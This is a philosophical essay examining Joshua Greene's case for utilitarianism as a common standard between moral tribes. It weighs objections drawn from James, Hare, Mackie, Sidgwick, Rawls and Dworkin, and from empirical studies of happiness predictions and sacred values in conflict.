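William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), starts from the fact that people want things. He imagines a universe that contains only physical objects, where nothing could be better or worse than anything else because nobody is there to care. If one conscious being enters this universe, whatever he wants is good, since there is no other opinion to correct his. If a second being arrives, the two may want incompatible things, and each will be tempted to imagine a moral order that backs his own view.

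James thinks this imagined order is a superstition, or at best a stand-in for the demands of some real thinker, such as God. The demands themselves are real, and each creates an obligation. He calls claim and obligation "coextensive terms". If any creature wants something, however slight the want and however weak the creature, others ought to satisfy it unless it conflicts with another creature's demand. He challenges anyone who disagrees to prove why the want should not be satisfied.

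Demands conflict. A man cannot marry both Amelia and Henrietta, or drink and smoke heavily and keep his nerves in good condition. James therefore looks for a way to rank demands, and considers tests others have proposed, including God's will, the survival of the species and the capacity to bring happiness. He thinks happiness is the best of these, but people want many things without aiming at happiness, so he widens the test to cover anything that anyone demands. He concludes that the best act satisfies as many demands as possible. When some ideals have to lose, he thinks the winners should be those that destroy the fewest others, and the winning side should try to give the losers some of what they wanted.

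James doubts that philosophers can work out the answers in advance. "Better chaos forever than an order based on any closet-philosopher's rule," he writes. He thinks socialists, free-traders and prohibitionists are running experiments, which people should judge by how much complaint follows. He gives existing customs some initial trust because they have come through such experiments, but he thinks people may always try to improve on them, as they did when they abandoned slavery and judicial torture.

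This would appeal to Greene's herders in one respect, because the northerner's wish to keep what he earns would count in its own right, whether or not keeping it made him happier. But James's argument for giving demands this status is weak. His example of a lifeless universe shows at most that nothing is good unless somebody cares about something. It doesn't follow that whatever one person cares about gives everyone else an obligation. *Strenuous Moral Living*, an essay on James's ethics, makes a similar point when it describes him as analysing the conditions under which moral words make sense. A northerner can agree that his field matters to the southerner who wants it and still deny that he has any obligation to give it up. James's challenge to "prove why not" assumes that the northerner has the burden of proof.

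James is also unclear about how to add up obligations. He says that a desire creates an obligation in proportion to its size, but he talks both of satisfying the greatest number of demands and of causing the least total dissatisfaction. Suppose twenty herders would each lose 1 unit of satisfaction if the bells were taken off their sheep, and one herder who can't sleep for the noise would lose 30 if the bells stayed on. Keeping the bells would satisfy the greatest number of demands, but removing them would cause less total dissatisfaction, 20 units instead of 30.

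He also describes a case that is a problem for either method. Millions of people could live in permanent happiness on the single condition that one lost soul, far away, lived a life of lonely torture. James says we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept this bargain, yet the lost soul seems to lose by any count of demands. James could reply that the horror people feel is itself a demand against the bargain, but then the soul's fate would depend on how much horror the millions felt.

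### Benevolence and the meaning of "ought"

Smart avoids the weak step in James's argument because he addresses people who already want others to be happy. He appeals to generalised benevolence, which differs from altruism in the sense of putting others first. If two people each try to let the other through a door first, he observes in his 1973 defence of utilitarianism, neither gets through. A benevolent person counts herself as neither more nor less important than anyone else, so benevolent people who agree about the facts will all rank the options in the same way. This makes benevolence a good basis for a common standard, at least for people in whom it is strong.

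R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), tried to reach a utilitarian conclusion without assuming that people are benevolent. He thought moral judgements were prescriptions, which resemble commands more than reports, and like Smart he denied that they describe moral facts. Unlike an ordinary command, a moral prescription is universal. Someone who says "I ought to do this to you" has to accept that others should do the same to him in any situation exactly like this one, including an imaginary one in which he has your position and your wants.

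Suppose a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and wonders whether he ought to move it. The owner would prefer that he leave it alone. Before the driver can say that he ought to move it, he has to imagine being the owner, with the owner's preferences. Hare claims that the driver cannot fully know what this would be like without forming, now, a preference as strong as the owner's about what should happen to him if he were the owner. He then has two preferences of his own, one for parking and one for leaving the bicycle where it is, and should act on the stronger one. If he wants to park more than the owner wants the bicycle left alone, he ought to move it.

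The same reasoning applies when an act affects a thousand people. The person deciding has to take on all their preferences and choose what satisfies them best overall. Hare concludes that the logic of "ought", together with the facts about what people want, leads to a form of utilitarianism.

The doubtful step in Hare's argument is from knowing what another person wants to wanting it too. A wrestler can know vividly how much his opponent wants to win, and even imagine being him, without wanting him to win. Hare would answer that the wrestler has not really imagined being his opponent, but the step then holds only because the standard for imagination is so demanding. Hare also admits that a person can consistently refuse to make moral judgements at all, and the logic of "ought" doesn't constrain such a person.

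In his dissertation, Greene denies that utilitarianism is built into moral language or concepts. Even if it were, an argument like Hare's would be of limited use in a dispute. If it persuaded the Great Elder that "ought" has a utilitarian logic, he could reply that he cares about what people deserve and will use another word for it, and the quarrel over the pasture would continue.

### Morality as an invention

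J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) is the best-known defence of moral error theory. Greene recalls that as a student, when he still believed in moral truth, he found the book in a shop, read the subtitle and put it straight back on the shelf.

Mackie thinks people still need morality. Human sympathies are limited and resources are scarce, so he expects people left to themselves to hurt each other, and he thinks they can devise rules to prevent this. This is close to Greene's position, but Mackie rejects utilitarianism as unworkable, calling it "the ethics of fantasy". He thinks nearly everyone will go on caring most about themselves, their families and their friends. In his view, teaching them an ideal of equal concern for everyone does harm, because they learn to profess moral principles without acting on them. He prefers a morality that gives people room to pursue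 their own goals and limits how far they may interfere with each other.

Greene's dissertation starts from a similar denial of moral truth. He argues that moral realism worsens conflict, so people should stop talking as though there were moral facts, and especially about rights and duties. He proposes that they discuss public questions in utilitarian terms instead.

Greene thinks that moral certainty benefits individuals but harms the group, as adding animals to the overgrazed pasture does in Hardin's story. Someone who is sure that she has the truth on her side won't compromise, and this often gets her what she wants, just as a customer may get her price by convincing a car salesman that she won't pay a penny more. Being certain is also pleasant. But when everyone is certain, people can't reach agreements. Greene calls moral realism a form of pollution, and he thinks that only voluntary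 restraint can reduce it, since governments cannot outlaw a way of thinking.

Greene defends utilitarian talk by its effects. Whether it has those effects is an empirical question, and there is some reason to doubt it. People who believe in moral truth can distrust their own grasp of it, and people who think their values are merely their own may still fight for them without mercy. Even if Greene is right about the effects, his comparison with the pasture raises a problem, because whoever gives up certainty first loses a bargaining advantage to everyone who keeps it. He acknowledges that the idea may even harm the people who adopt it while they are few. A northerner could therefore accept the whole argument and still sensibly wait for the southerners to give up certainty first.

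Greene answers Mackie's objection by arguing that a utilitarian can treat human nature as a constraint, like the weather. Nobody blames people for failing to do what a storm prevents. Similarly, people who can't love strangers as much as their own children can be as impartial as they are able to be and support institutions that make them more so. Greene still holds impartiality as an ideal, and says that if he could, he would rewire human minds so that people loved each other as they love themselves.

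This answer works fairly well for public decisions. A council can give every family's welfare equal weight when it sets grazing rules, even though no councillor does so in private life. It works less well for private decisions, because people who say "I can't" often mean "I don't want to". Greene concedes that the two can be hard to tell apart but insists that they differ.

### From denial to agnosticism

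Greene explains his later agnosticism about moral truth in a long note to *Moral Tribes* (pp. 373-374). Some moral views are better than others by standards that hardly anyone disputes, because they contain no contradictions and don't depend on false beliefs. One could call whatever remains after removing these flaws the moral truth. But people might remove them all and still disagree. Greene imagines a perfectly rational and well-informed psychopath who sees nothing wrong with torturing kittens. We would already need access to the moral truth to insist that no such person could exist. If he could exist, a person can reject the moral truth without making any mistake. Truth doesn't normally work like that, since anyone who denies that the sun is larger than the earth is wrong.

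In 2002 this persuaded Greene that there is no moral truth. In 2013 he left the question open and said that people can work on improving their moral beliefs whatever they call the result (p. 188).

Greene still has to say what makes a metamorality good, and in another note he answers that one works if people are generally satisfied with it (p. 371). He compares it to a minimum drinking age. People can be satisfied with a drinking age of twenty-one without believing that twenty-one is the morally correct number, and they can support the law for different reasons.

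This model is attractive because the tribes would not have to share any first principle. But the drinking age is an easy case. People want the law to set some age, and not much depends on whether it is twenty or twenty-one, whereas northerners who lose their fences lose a way of life. "Generally satisfied" is also ambiguous. If it means that total satisfaction is as high as possible, Greene is using something very like utilitarianism to judge whether utilitarianism works. If it means that most people accept the standard, a short list of basic rights might be more widely accepted than utilitarianism.

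### The redundancy objection

Kraaijeveld and Sauer credit Rosenqvist with the objection that conflict between tribes does not need to be resolved if there is no moral truth. They call this the redundancy objection.

1. People need a cure for a state of affairs only if that state of affairs is bad.
2. Conflict between tribes is bad only if it is true that such conflict is morally bad.
3. There are no moral truths.
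4. So conflict between tribes is not bad, and nobody needs a cure for it.

Premise 3 was Greene's view in 2002. To apply the objection to his later view, a critic has to replace that premise with the claim that nobody knows any moral truths. The conclusion is then only that nobody knows whether conflict between tribes needs a cure. That is much less damaging, because people often have good reason to guard against something that may be bad.

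Premise 2 is the weak one. People can want to end a feud because it hurts them, just as a person with a toothache goes to the dentist without asking whether toothache is morally bad. Kraaijeveld and Sauer, who reply along these lines, also suggest that one might value cooperation for the technological progress it brings, but they admit that such arguments may contain hidden moral assumptions. It is safer to rely on the wish not to be hurt.

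The reply works only for people who have the relevant wants. Greene's refusal to argue with people who don't care about a stranger's suffering (p. 191) is a minor limitation if it excludes only psychopaths. The ordinary believer who would gladly save a stranger's kneecap, but would rather fight for a generation than share holy ground with people who bare their earlobes, is a more serious problem. He passes Greene's test and wants peace, but he wants something else more. The strength of the reason also depends on people's circumstances. A tribe that could seize the whole pasture with few losses has much less to gain from a settlement than the tribe it would drive out.

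Wanting peace doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism either. Bina (2024), in *Moral Conflict Resolution and Normative Adjustment*, also tries to resolve moral conflicts without assuming that there are moral truths. On his pragmatist view, people should gather evidence, correct for biased ways of deciding and offer reasons that everyone affected can assess. This will sometimes favor the option with the best consequences and sometimes the one that respects a duty, and Bina thinks both can be justified in their contexts. People who want to stop fighting could choose his method instead of Greene's. Its disadvantage is that two tribes might follow it honestly and still have two acceptable answers, and they would then need another way to choose.

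### Why some utilitarians think the standard must be true

People most need a reason to follow a moral standard when it goes against them, and their wants may be too weak to support it then. Ruth Anna Putnam argues in *William James and Moral Objectivity* that we can withstand serious temptation only if moral norms are more than our own feelings. She points out that people who give in tend to tell themselves that what they failed to do wasn't really their duty, which is easy if duties are only feelings, because feelings change. James similarly thought that purely human demands would not bring out people's greatest moral efforts. He made this point in an essay that, as Slater shows in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, also includes a practical argument for religious faith.

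These are reasons to want a standard that is true, or that people believe to be true, but wanting one is different from having one. Sidgwick thought he had one. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he looked for principles that are clear, still seem evident after careful reflection, are consistent with each other, and aren't disputed by people equally competent to judge. He thought most everyday rules failed these tests. "Keep your promises" seems evident until one considers promises obtained by fraud, or promises that have become ruinous to keep.

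A few abstract principles survived Sidgwick's scrutiny. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual matters no more than the equal good of any other. Another is that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just part of it. From these he inferred that each person ought to care about anyone else's good as much as her own, except where it is smaller or less certain. He argued separately that the only ultimate good is desirable consciousness, or happiness, and so arrived at utilitarianism.

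But Sidgwick also found it reasonable for a person to put his own happiness first, and could not show that this was a mistake. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that evolution would have led people to favour themselves and their relatives whether or not they had good reason to, so the feeling that one's own happiness comes first is poor evidence that it does. They find universal benevolence much harder to explain this way, since acting on it would not help people spread their genes, and they credit it to reason. If they are right, the northerner who refuses to weigh everyone's welfare equally is making a mistake. The redundancy objection would not arise, because it would be true that the suffering conflict causes is bad.

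Greene read their argument in manuscript and thought it about as compelling as such arguments get (p. 373). He rejects it partly because of a test he takes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. People can know that pushing the man off the footbridge to stop the trolley would produce the most happiness and still sensibly ask whether pushing him is right. So the claim that the right act is the one that maximises happiness isn't self-evident, even if it is true.

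More modest principles have the same problem. "Torturing kittens is wrong" is open to doubt if torturing one kitten would save a million people. Adding "unless there is a good enough reason" removes the doubt but leaves the principle almost empty, since a good enough reason is one that would justify the torture (p. 372).

Greene admits that this doesn't settle the matter, since a sentence with a long string of "nots" may be self-evidently true even if nobody can see that without counting them. Sidgwick claimed only that his principles were evident to people who reflected on them carefully, so he could say that enough careful thought would settle the question about the footbridge. Sidgwick's fourth condition is a bigger problem, because he thought that disagreement among experts should reduce one's confidence, and Greene reports that most moral philosophers reject utilitarianism (p. 204).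 The realists can reply that many of them accept the principle about the point of view of the universe and reject only what utilitarians infer from it. Even so, a southerner could hardly expect a northerner to give up his fences for an axiom whose implications the experts dispute.

It is also unclear how much a known moral truth would help. In *Ethical Pragmatism*, Donelson imagines an all-knowing being called Delphi that answers every historical and scientific question and whose instructions let people cure diseases and travel through deep space. Delphi then announces that slavery is always permissible and that killing one's firstborn child is obligatory. Some people decide that Delphi isn't omniscient and others believe it, but nobody acts on the announcement. Donelson concludes that moral facts would guide people only when they matched what people had concluded through their own deliberation,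 so moral deliberation can go on without moral facts.

The example is persuasive largely because what Delphi announces is horrifying. If it had announced that eating meat was wrong, or that rich people owed poor strangers far more than they were giving, some listeners would probably have changed their behaviour, because many people already suspect these things. A known truth might therefore make a difference in disputes where people are wavering, but it would do less in the disputes Greene finds most intractable, where neither side has doubts.

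### Greene's ideal values

In *You Can't Learn About Morality from Brain Scans*, his review of *Moral Tribes*, Thomas Nagel argues that Greene assumes the kind of moral truth he claims to do without. Greene writes that he spends money on his own children that would do more good for distant starving children, and that he doesn't intend to stop. He says he would rather know he is a hypocrite than mistake the moral limitations typical of his species for "ideal values".

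Nagel objects to the word "hypocrite" because a hypocrite professes beliefs he doesn't hold, while Greene seems to hold his beliefs and fail to live by them. Such a failure implies that there are values by which people should ideally live, and Nagel points out that no fact of psychology could establish that. Greene also asks readers to imagine choosing which of two species to create, one like us and one whose members care about everyone as much as they care about themselves and their families. He expects readers to choose the impartial species, and thinks this choice shows that something is wrong with ours.

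Greene could defend himself by returning to his dissertation, where he explains his ideal by what he would do if he could rewire the human mind. On that reading, his "ideal values" are the ones he would choose for the world and expects other people to choose too. This is a psychological claim and doesn't require moral truth. But it gives him no basis for calling partiality a limitation in anyone who would choose differently. A mother might prefer to create the species like us because she thinks the special love between parents and children is one of the best things in life. If there is no moral truth for her to miss, Greene can say only that he would have chosen the other species. Nagel finds it more attractive to combine personal attachments with impartial concern than to treat the attachments as obstacles to an ideal.

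Greene's proposal for settling disputes doesn't depend on his winning this argument. The herders could agree to weigh everyone's happiness equally when they divide the pasture, and still think that a mother who loves her own children most does nothing wrong.

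## Which measure of a person's good different groups could share

Groups that agree to give everyone's welfare equal weight still have to decide what counts as welfare. Greene counts the quality of people's experience, which is what he means by happiness. Economists more often count satisfied preferences, so a woman's life goes better when more of what she wants happens, whether or not she feels anything as a result. Survey researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. The political philosopher John Rawls thought public institutions should compare people's shares of "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which people need whatever else they want, rather than try to measure how well their lives go.

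Feeding a hungry child is good for the child by all four measures. The measures give different results for a hypothetical hermit who lives beside a shrine, eats little, is often cold and lonely, and says she would not trade her life for any other. Her neighbours could move her to a warm house in the village, where she could no longer tend the shrine.

| Measure | At the shrine | In the village |
|---|---|---|
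| Quality of experience | Poor, because of cold, hunger and loneliness | Better |
| Satisfaction of preferences | High, since she has what she wants most | Lower |
| Satisfaction with her life, out of 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Primary goods | All the basic liberties, almost no income | The same liberties, a decent income |

Whether the move would benefit her depends on the measure used. A philosopher can choose the measure that gives the best account of welfare, but the tribes need one they can all accept while they still disagree about shrines. They might not all accept a measure even if it were right about welfare.

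### Experience and the machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it would seem to her that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do these things, not only to experience doing them. If he is right, a standard that counts only experience leaves out something people care about.

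According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated Nozick's thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Experiments have since made the argument look weaker. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* describes two surveys by the philosopher Dan Weijers. In one, only 16 per cent of 79 people said they would plug into Nozick's machine. In the other, Weijers rewrote the story to remove features that he thought distorted people's answers, and 54.5 per cent of 82 people said that a character called Boris should choose the machine.

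De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people who refuse the experience machine may be averse to risk or attached to the life they already have. He reverses the case by imagining people who learn that their present lives are simulated and can choose to unplug. Someone who cared only about reality would unplug at once, but someone attached to the status quo might stay. De Brigard thinks people's responses support the status quo explanation.

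These results help hedonists more than they help Greene. Even in the version most favourable to the machine, nearly half the participants thought Boris should choose reality. That much disagreement may not refute hedonism as a theory of welfare, but it counts against happiness as a common currency that different groups could share.

Greene has a better reply. He only needs a measure that is good enough for the disputes people have, and no council will ever vote on the experience machine. People would really be farming and raising their children whether they had common herds or private plots, so a measure that ignores the value of reality will still rank the two systems correctly.

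But some of those disputes resemble Nozick's case. Suppose new schools would lead the children of the tribe that covers its earlobes to stop caring about the custom, and in thirty years everyone would be a little happier as a result. If we judge the tribe's good by its members' experience, the schools are good for it. But the elders would see the schools as the end of the tribe, and would not welcome their grandchildren's contentment, just as Nozick's readers do not welcome the pleasures of the tank.

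### Salvation

A believer who ranks salvation above happiness is a harder case, and counting the afterlife as experience doesn't solve the problem. If heaven is endless bliss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any number of good harvests. The total would then depend almost entirely on which tribe was right about how to reach heaven, which they cannot settle.

The other possibility is to count only experience in this life. Courts and councils in mixed societies do much the same, and many believers accept this for taxes and drains. A believer might also accept it for grazing rules, but not for a decision to plough up the shrine, because the decision would then leave out salvation, which she thinks matters most.

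A utilitarian can take account of the believer's beliefs by counting the distress she would feel if the shrine were gone, but this misdescribes her complaint. If someone offered her a drug that would stop her minding, the utilitarian would have to see it as a solution, while the believer would see it as a further injury.

### When people expect to be less happy

Greene could answer that hermits and martyrs are rare and that most people, most of the time, want what they think will make them happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They described choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night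 and a $140,000 job that allowed six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier.

In 83 per cent of cases, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. In the Denver sample, 12 per cent would take the better-paid job although they expected to be happier in the other, and only 1 per cent would do the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

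The students' choices and their predictions of happiness matched least often on questions that resembled important decisions in their own lives. Excluding those who expected no difference in happiness, 35 per cent would choose the more practical career although they expected to be happier following their passion, and 3 per cent would do the reverse. Similarly, 22 per cent preferred a highly selective college to a more sociable one that they thought would make them happier. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5 per cent gave mismatched answers.

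The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, and the other eleven aspects together explained 21 per cent. All twelve together explained 41 per cent, so the other eleven added little to what happiness alone explained. Of those eleven, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status mattered most.

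This is good evidence for Greene's modest claim that happiness lies behind many other values. A student who gives up some of her own happiness for her family's isn't departing from his standard, since it counts their happiness too. But purpose and status are harder to redescribe as somebody's happiness. A measure that matches people's choices between fruits but fails most often on the choices they think important will also tend to fail in the disputes groups care about most.

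All the choices were hypothetical, and the participants only predicted how happy they would be. Some who chose the money may have been mistaken by their own standards. Other psychologists think that people who are trying to be sensible give too little weight to how they will feel. The survey can't show which mismatches were errors and which reflected other values, and a southerner and a northerner would probably classify them differently.

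In Denver, 17 per cent of answers were mismatched when the researchers asked about happiness, compared with 11 per cent when they asked which option would make people more satisfied with their lives. This supports life satisfaction as a shared measure. When the hermit rates her life 9 out of 10, she judges it by her own values, so she can accept the measure without agreeing that comfort matters more than prayer.

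People's ratings of their own lives are hard to use as a shared measure because they depend on what each group teaches its members to expect. Suppose a woman whose tribe raised her to want nothing beyond the household rates her life 8. She learns to read, begins to resent what she has missed and rates her life 6, yet nothing would persuade her to go back. Reformers will say that the 8 was too high, and her elders will say that the 6 proves reading did her harm. Even if the tribes agreed about her, they would still have to settle whether one person's 8 means the same as another's.

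Some of the same researchers published a much larger study, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than a million choices about 126 aspects of well-being from 3,358 online respondents. (Another version of the paper uses about half a million choices from 896 respondents.) They estimated how much people would value one more point on a 100-point scale for each aspect. People valued family well-being, financial security and health most, and the researchers suggest that theories of well-being may put too much emphasis on abstract ideas such as happiness and life satisfaction. Greene could answer that people value health and security largely because losing them makes life miserable. Still, the result weakens any argument that happiness is the natural common currency because people say it is what they want.

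### Preferences about how others live

If people often choose something other than happiness, it seems fairer to count whatever they choose. The hermit's wish to tend her shrine then counts for as much as it matters to her, whether or not tending it makes her happy. Of the four measures, this one seems to give people the most say in what counts as their own good.

Measuring a person's good by whether their desires are fulfilled also counts too much. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. Long after Parfit has forgotten him, the stranger recovers. Parfit's desire has been fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this has made Parfit's life better.

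Preferences about other people can also distort a public decision. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person herself will have or do, from external preferences, which concern what others will have or do. Suppose two families want water from a spring that can irrigate only one field. The northern family's preference has a strength of 6 and the southern family's has a strength of 4. Three neighbours have no use for the water, but they think northerners are inferior, and each has a preference of strength 1 that the southerners get it. The southern family wins by 7 to 6, and the northerners lose their crop because of what the neighbours think of them.

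Dworkin called this double counting because the southern family's claim benefits from its own preference and again from the preferences of people who favour it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody counts twice, because each neighbour adds only his own preference, and ignoring it would mean not counting him at all. Hart is right about the arithmetic.

Dworkin later gave the argument a better form. He imagined a community in which many people love a woman named Sarah so much that they want her preferences to count double. If officials satisfy this wish because they weigh everyone's preferences equally, Sarah's end up with more weight than anyone else's. Similarly, a utilitarian who counts the neighbours' contempt for northerners lets the view that people aren't equals shape the result of a procedure meant to treat them as equals.

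### Deciding which preferences to leave out

The economist John Harsanyi defended a preference-based utilitarianism that leaves out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarians help other people out of goodwill, which doesn't require helping a sadist be cruel. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin suggested filtering people's preferences before counting them. Others would count them all and rely on rights to block the worst results. One of Goodin's reasons is that people often disown some of their own preferences. For example, a man may envy his brother but be ashamed to have a public decision depend on that envy.

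These proposals work well in the case of the spring, since few people would defend the neighbours' contempt in public. They work less well for an elder who wants women to cover their earlobes. He feels no malice, would defend the rule to anyone, and thinks it is good for the women themselves. Harsanyi could exclude the elder's preference only by classifying it as a form of ill will, which the elder would consider a false accusation.

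Dworkin's distinction looks more neutral because it depends on what a preference is about, not on whether it is nice. It would exclude the elder's wish about women's earlobes, but also a southerner's wish that nobody in the valley should go hungry and a northerner's wish that all people should keep what they earn. The tribes are fighting over these preferences, so leaving them all out would make the calculation manageable mainly by removing the subject of the dispute.

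The boundary is also hard to draw without taking sides. The elder may say that his preference is personal, since he wants to live and raise his daughters in a decent village. A man who wants quiet neighbours says something similar, and most people would count his preference. Explaining why his preference about noise should count but the elder's about earlobes should not requires a moral view about what people may reasonably demand of each other.

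Some philosophers would count only what a person wants for her own sake, which deals with the case of Parfit's stranger. This is a plausible account of what benefits someone, and it doesn't judge whether her wants are good or bad. But the hermit wants the shrine tended for her god's sake, so her strongest wish would not count. If the tribes used this rule to divide the land, they would be assuming welfarism, the view that only benefits to people should affect the decision. The northerners' Great Elder rejects that view.

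So every way of excluding preferences depends on the kind of moral judgement that counting preferences was supposed to avoid. Utilitarians can reply that the judgement may be small, because anyone who has agreed to give people equal weight has already agreed not to act on a wish that some people should have less. This justifies ignoring contempt for northerners, but it does not settle the question of earlobes, because the elder's rule need not deny anyone equal weight.

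Going back to measuring people's good by their experience doesn't avoid the problem either. Someone still has to decide whether to count the pleasure the neighbours would get from seeing the northerners go without water, or the elder's suffering when he sees a bare earlobe. The advantage of experience is that wishes about other people matter only when somebody feels something, so a prejudice against people one never meets or hears about has no effect on the total.

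### The monument

Even when a preference harms nobody, a person's claim on others to help satisfy it may be weaker than the strength of the preference suggests. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon says it doesn't follow that the man's claim to others' help with the monument is as strong as a claim to their help in getting enough to eat.

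Suppose a village has enough money to meet only one request. One man's desire for a monument has a strength of 9, and his desire for food has a strength of 6. The woman next door wants food, and her desire has a strength of 7. Adding up preferences favours the monument, but most outsiders would feed the woman. If the man asked for both food and the monument, they would also be readier to give him the food, although he would rather have the monument.

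Scanlon concludes that people usually judge such claims by an objective standard, one that doesn't depend only on the preferences of the person concerned. Outsiders can see why food matters without sharing the man's religion, so food is a promising thing for rival groups to measure. The kneecap buttons likewise depend on harms that people recognise in strangers.

But Scanlon finds the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. If people call a need urgent because they think others ought to help with it, they cannot then use its urgency to explain why others ought to help. The man's tribe might also rank the monument above food, and say that the outsiders' standard is just what matters to people without a god.

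### Primary goods

In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls further argued that adding up satisfaction across people who want different things requires everyone to accept one ranking of whole lives, including people's goals in life. A monk and a merchant would have to agree, for example, that a successful merchant's life is better than a disappointed monk's. But the monk doesn't think he would be better off with a merchant's goals, however well they turned out. To accept the common ranking, he would have to see his faith as one source of satisfaction among others, which he should exchange if something else offered more. Rawls thought people with real commitments don't see themselves that way.

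Rawls also denied that the strength of a desire creates a claim on other people. *Preferences An Introduction and a Short Bibliography* opens with his remark that wants, "however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice", then quotes James, who took the opposite view. Rawls compared a man who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The second man needs more money to be equally satisfied. Rawls thought that people should take responsibility for their tastes, and that it would be unfair to give the second man a larger share because he hadn't.

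Rawls therefore suggested that citizens compare the means they have to pursue their goals. His list of primary goods contains the basic liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that come with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The monk and the merchant can both see that losing their liberty or all their money would be a loss, even if they disagree about what liberty and money are for.

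Because primary goods are only means, people with the same goods can differ in what they are able to do with them. The economist Amartya Sen noted that a person who cannot walk may need much more income than others to move around as freely. Someone also has to decide how much income makes up for the loss of a liberty. Rawls avoided most of that question by giving the basic liberties priority, but this is a substantial moral commitment that a hungry herder might reject.

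Not every group would want what is on the list, either. The southerners hold their animals in common and may regard private wealth as a danger to their way of life. A tribe that believes apostates go to hell won't see the freedom to leave the faith as a benefit to its children. Rawls accepted a limit of this kind. He was writing for citizens of a democratic society who already regard each other as free and equal, and Greene's tribes do not yet regard each other that way.

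Utilitarians who adopted primary goods would also have to stop trying to count welfare. They might instead use income and liberty as rough evidence of welfare, as many governments do, but Sen's problem would then apply to them too. Whenever that evidence was misleading, as with the person who cannot walk, they would have to say what welfare is, and the tribes would again have to choose among experience, preferences and satisfaction.

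### Offers that hardened opposition

Every measure so far assumes that people can accept losses of one kind in return for gains of another. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when people regard what they would lose as sacred. The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. They classed an issue as sacred for any participant who rejected all compromise on it, however great the benefit to their people. By this test, the land was sacred to 46 per cent of the settlers, and the right to return to their former homes was sacred to more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

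Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. For some of the students, the basic version was a two-state solution in which Palestinians gave up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added that Israel would pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The third included no payment, but Israel formally gave up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

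When the deal included the added benefit, opponents of the compromise who did not consider the issue sacred became less hostile, while those who did became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession made this second group less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. Among Palestinian students who held the issue sacred, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, although such concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deals would succeed.

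The added benefit wasn't always money. One version offered settlers a life of "peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism", and another offered refugees a life free from fear of Israeli violence. These benefits are close to what Greene means by happiness, and they had the same effect. So a dislike of bribes doesn't seem enough to explain the anger, though an offer of peace from an enemy can also sound like a threat.

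These experiments tested offers, whereas Greene is proposing a standard. A utilitarian can also take the anger into account. If paying people makes them more violent and an apology calms them, apologising produces the most welfare. This defends utilitarianism well as a criterion of the best outcome, but less well as a shared standard. The parties have to use a shared standard openly with each other, and these people were angered by the suggestion that enough welfare could compensate them.

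Atran (2025) reviews the later work in *What Sustains Wars*. He and his colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 Israelis and Palestinians between 2004 and 2013, and some of the settlers were responding to compensation their government was actually offering. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected the researchers' proposal of American aid for rebuilding, saying, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for 1948, though he called it only a beginning, since people had lost houses and land. Other Hamas leaders indicated they could accept financial compensation as part of a settlement if it came as blood payment, a traditional way of acknowledging a wrong.

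Atran also reports a survey of 500 people in Gaza from January 2025, after fifteen months of war. About a fifth both held a sacred commitment to Islamic law and identified strongly with Palestine, and they were the most willing to fight and die. Yet most respondents thought their people should accept an outcome short of eliminating Israel. The survey did not retest whether added incentives backfire, and the evidence for that effect still comes mainly from Atran and his collaborators.

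It is also unclear how far this applies to milder disputes. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on polarisation, warns that two brain-imaging studies of sacred values used participants chosen for their extreme views. The 2007 surveys covered broader populations, but ones still at the centre of a violent conflict. Participants who did not regard the issue as sacred responded to added benefits much as a utilitarian would hope, and they may resemble most people in most disputes over grazing or taxes.

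### Why give up a source of meaning?

Conning, a reviewer of *Moral Tribes*, raised a related doubt about Greene's choice of happiness. Conning suggested that the tribes would see maximising happiness as a weaker source of meaning than the customs and beliefs they already have. Kraaijeveld and Sauer call this the motivation objection.

They reply that Conning has redescribed the tragedy of commonsense morality and hasn't shown that the tribes can do without a metamorality. They also argue that meaning wouldn't make a better common currency. A source of meaning peculiar to one tribe can't be a common currency, and Greene can include any source that the tribes do share among the shared values. They add that a tribe can always join the discussion by explaining how much its customs contribute to its members' happiness.

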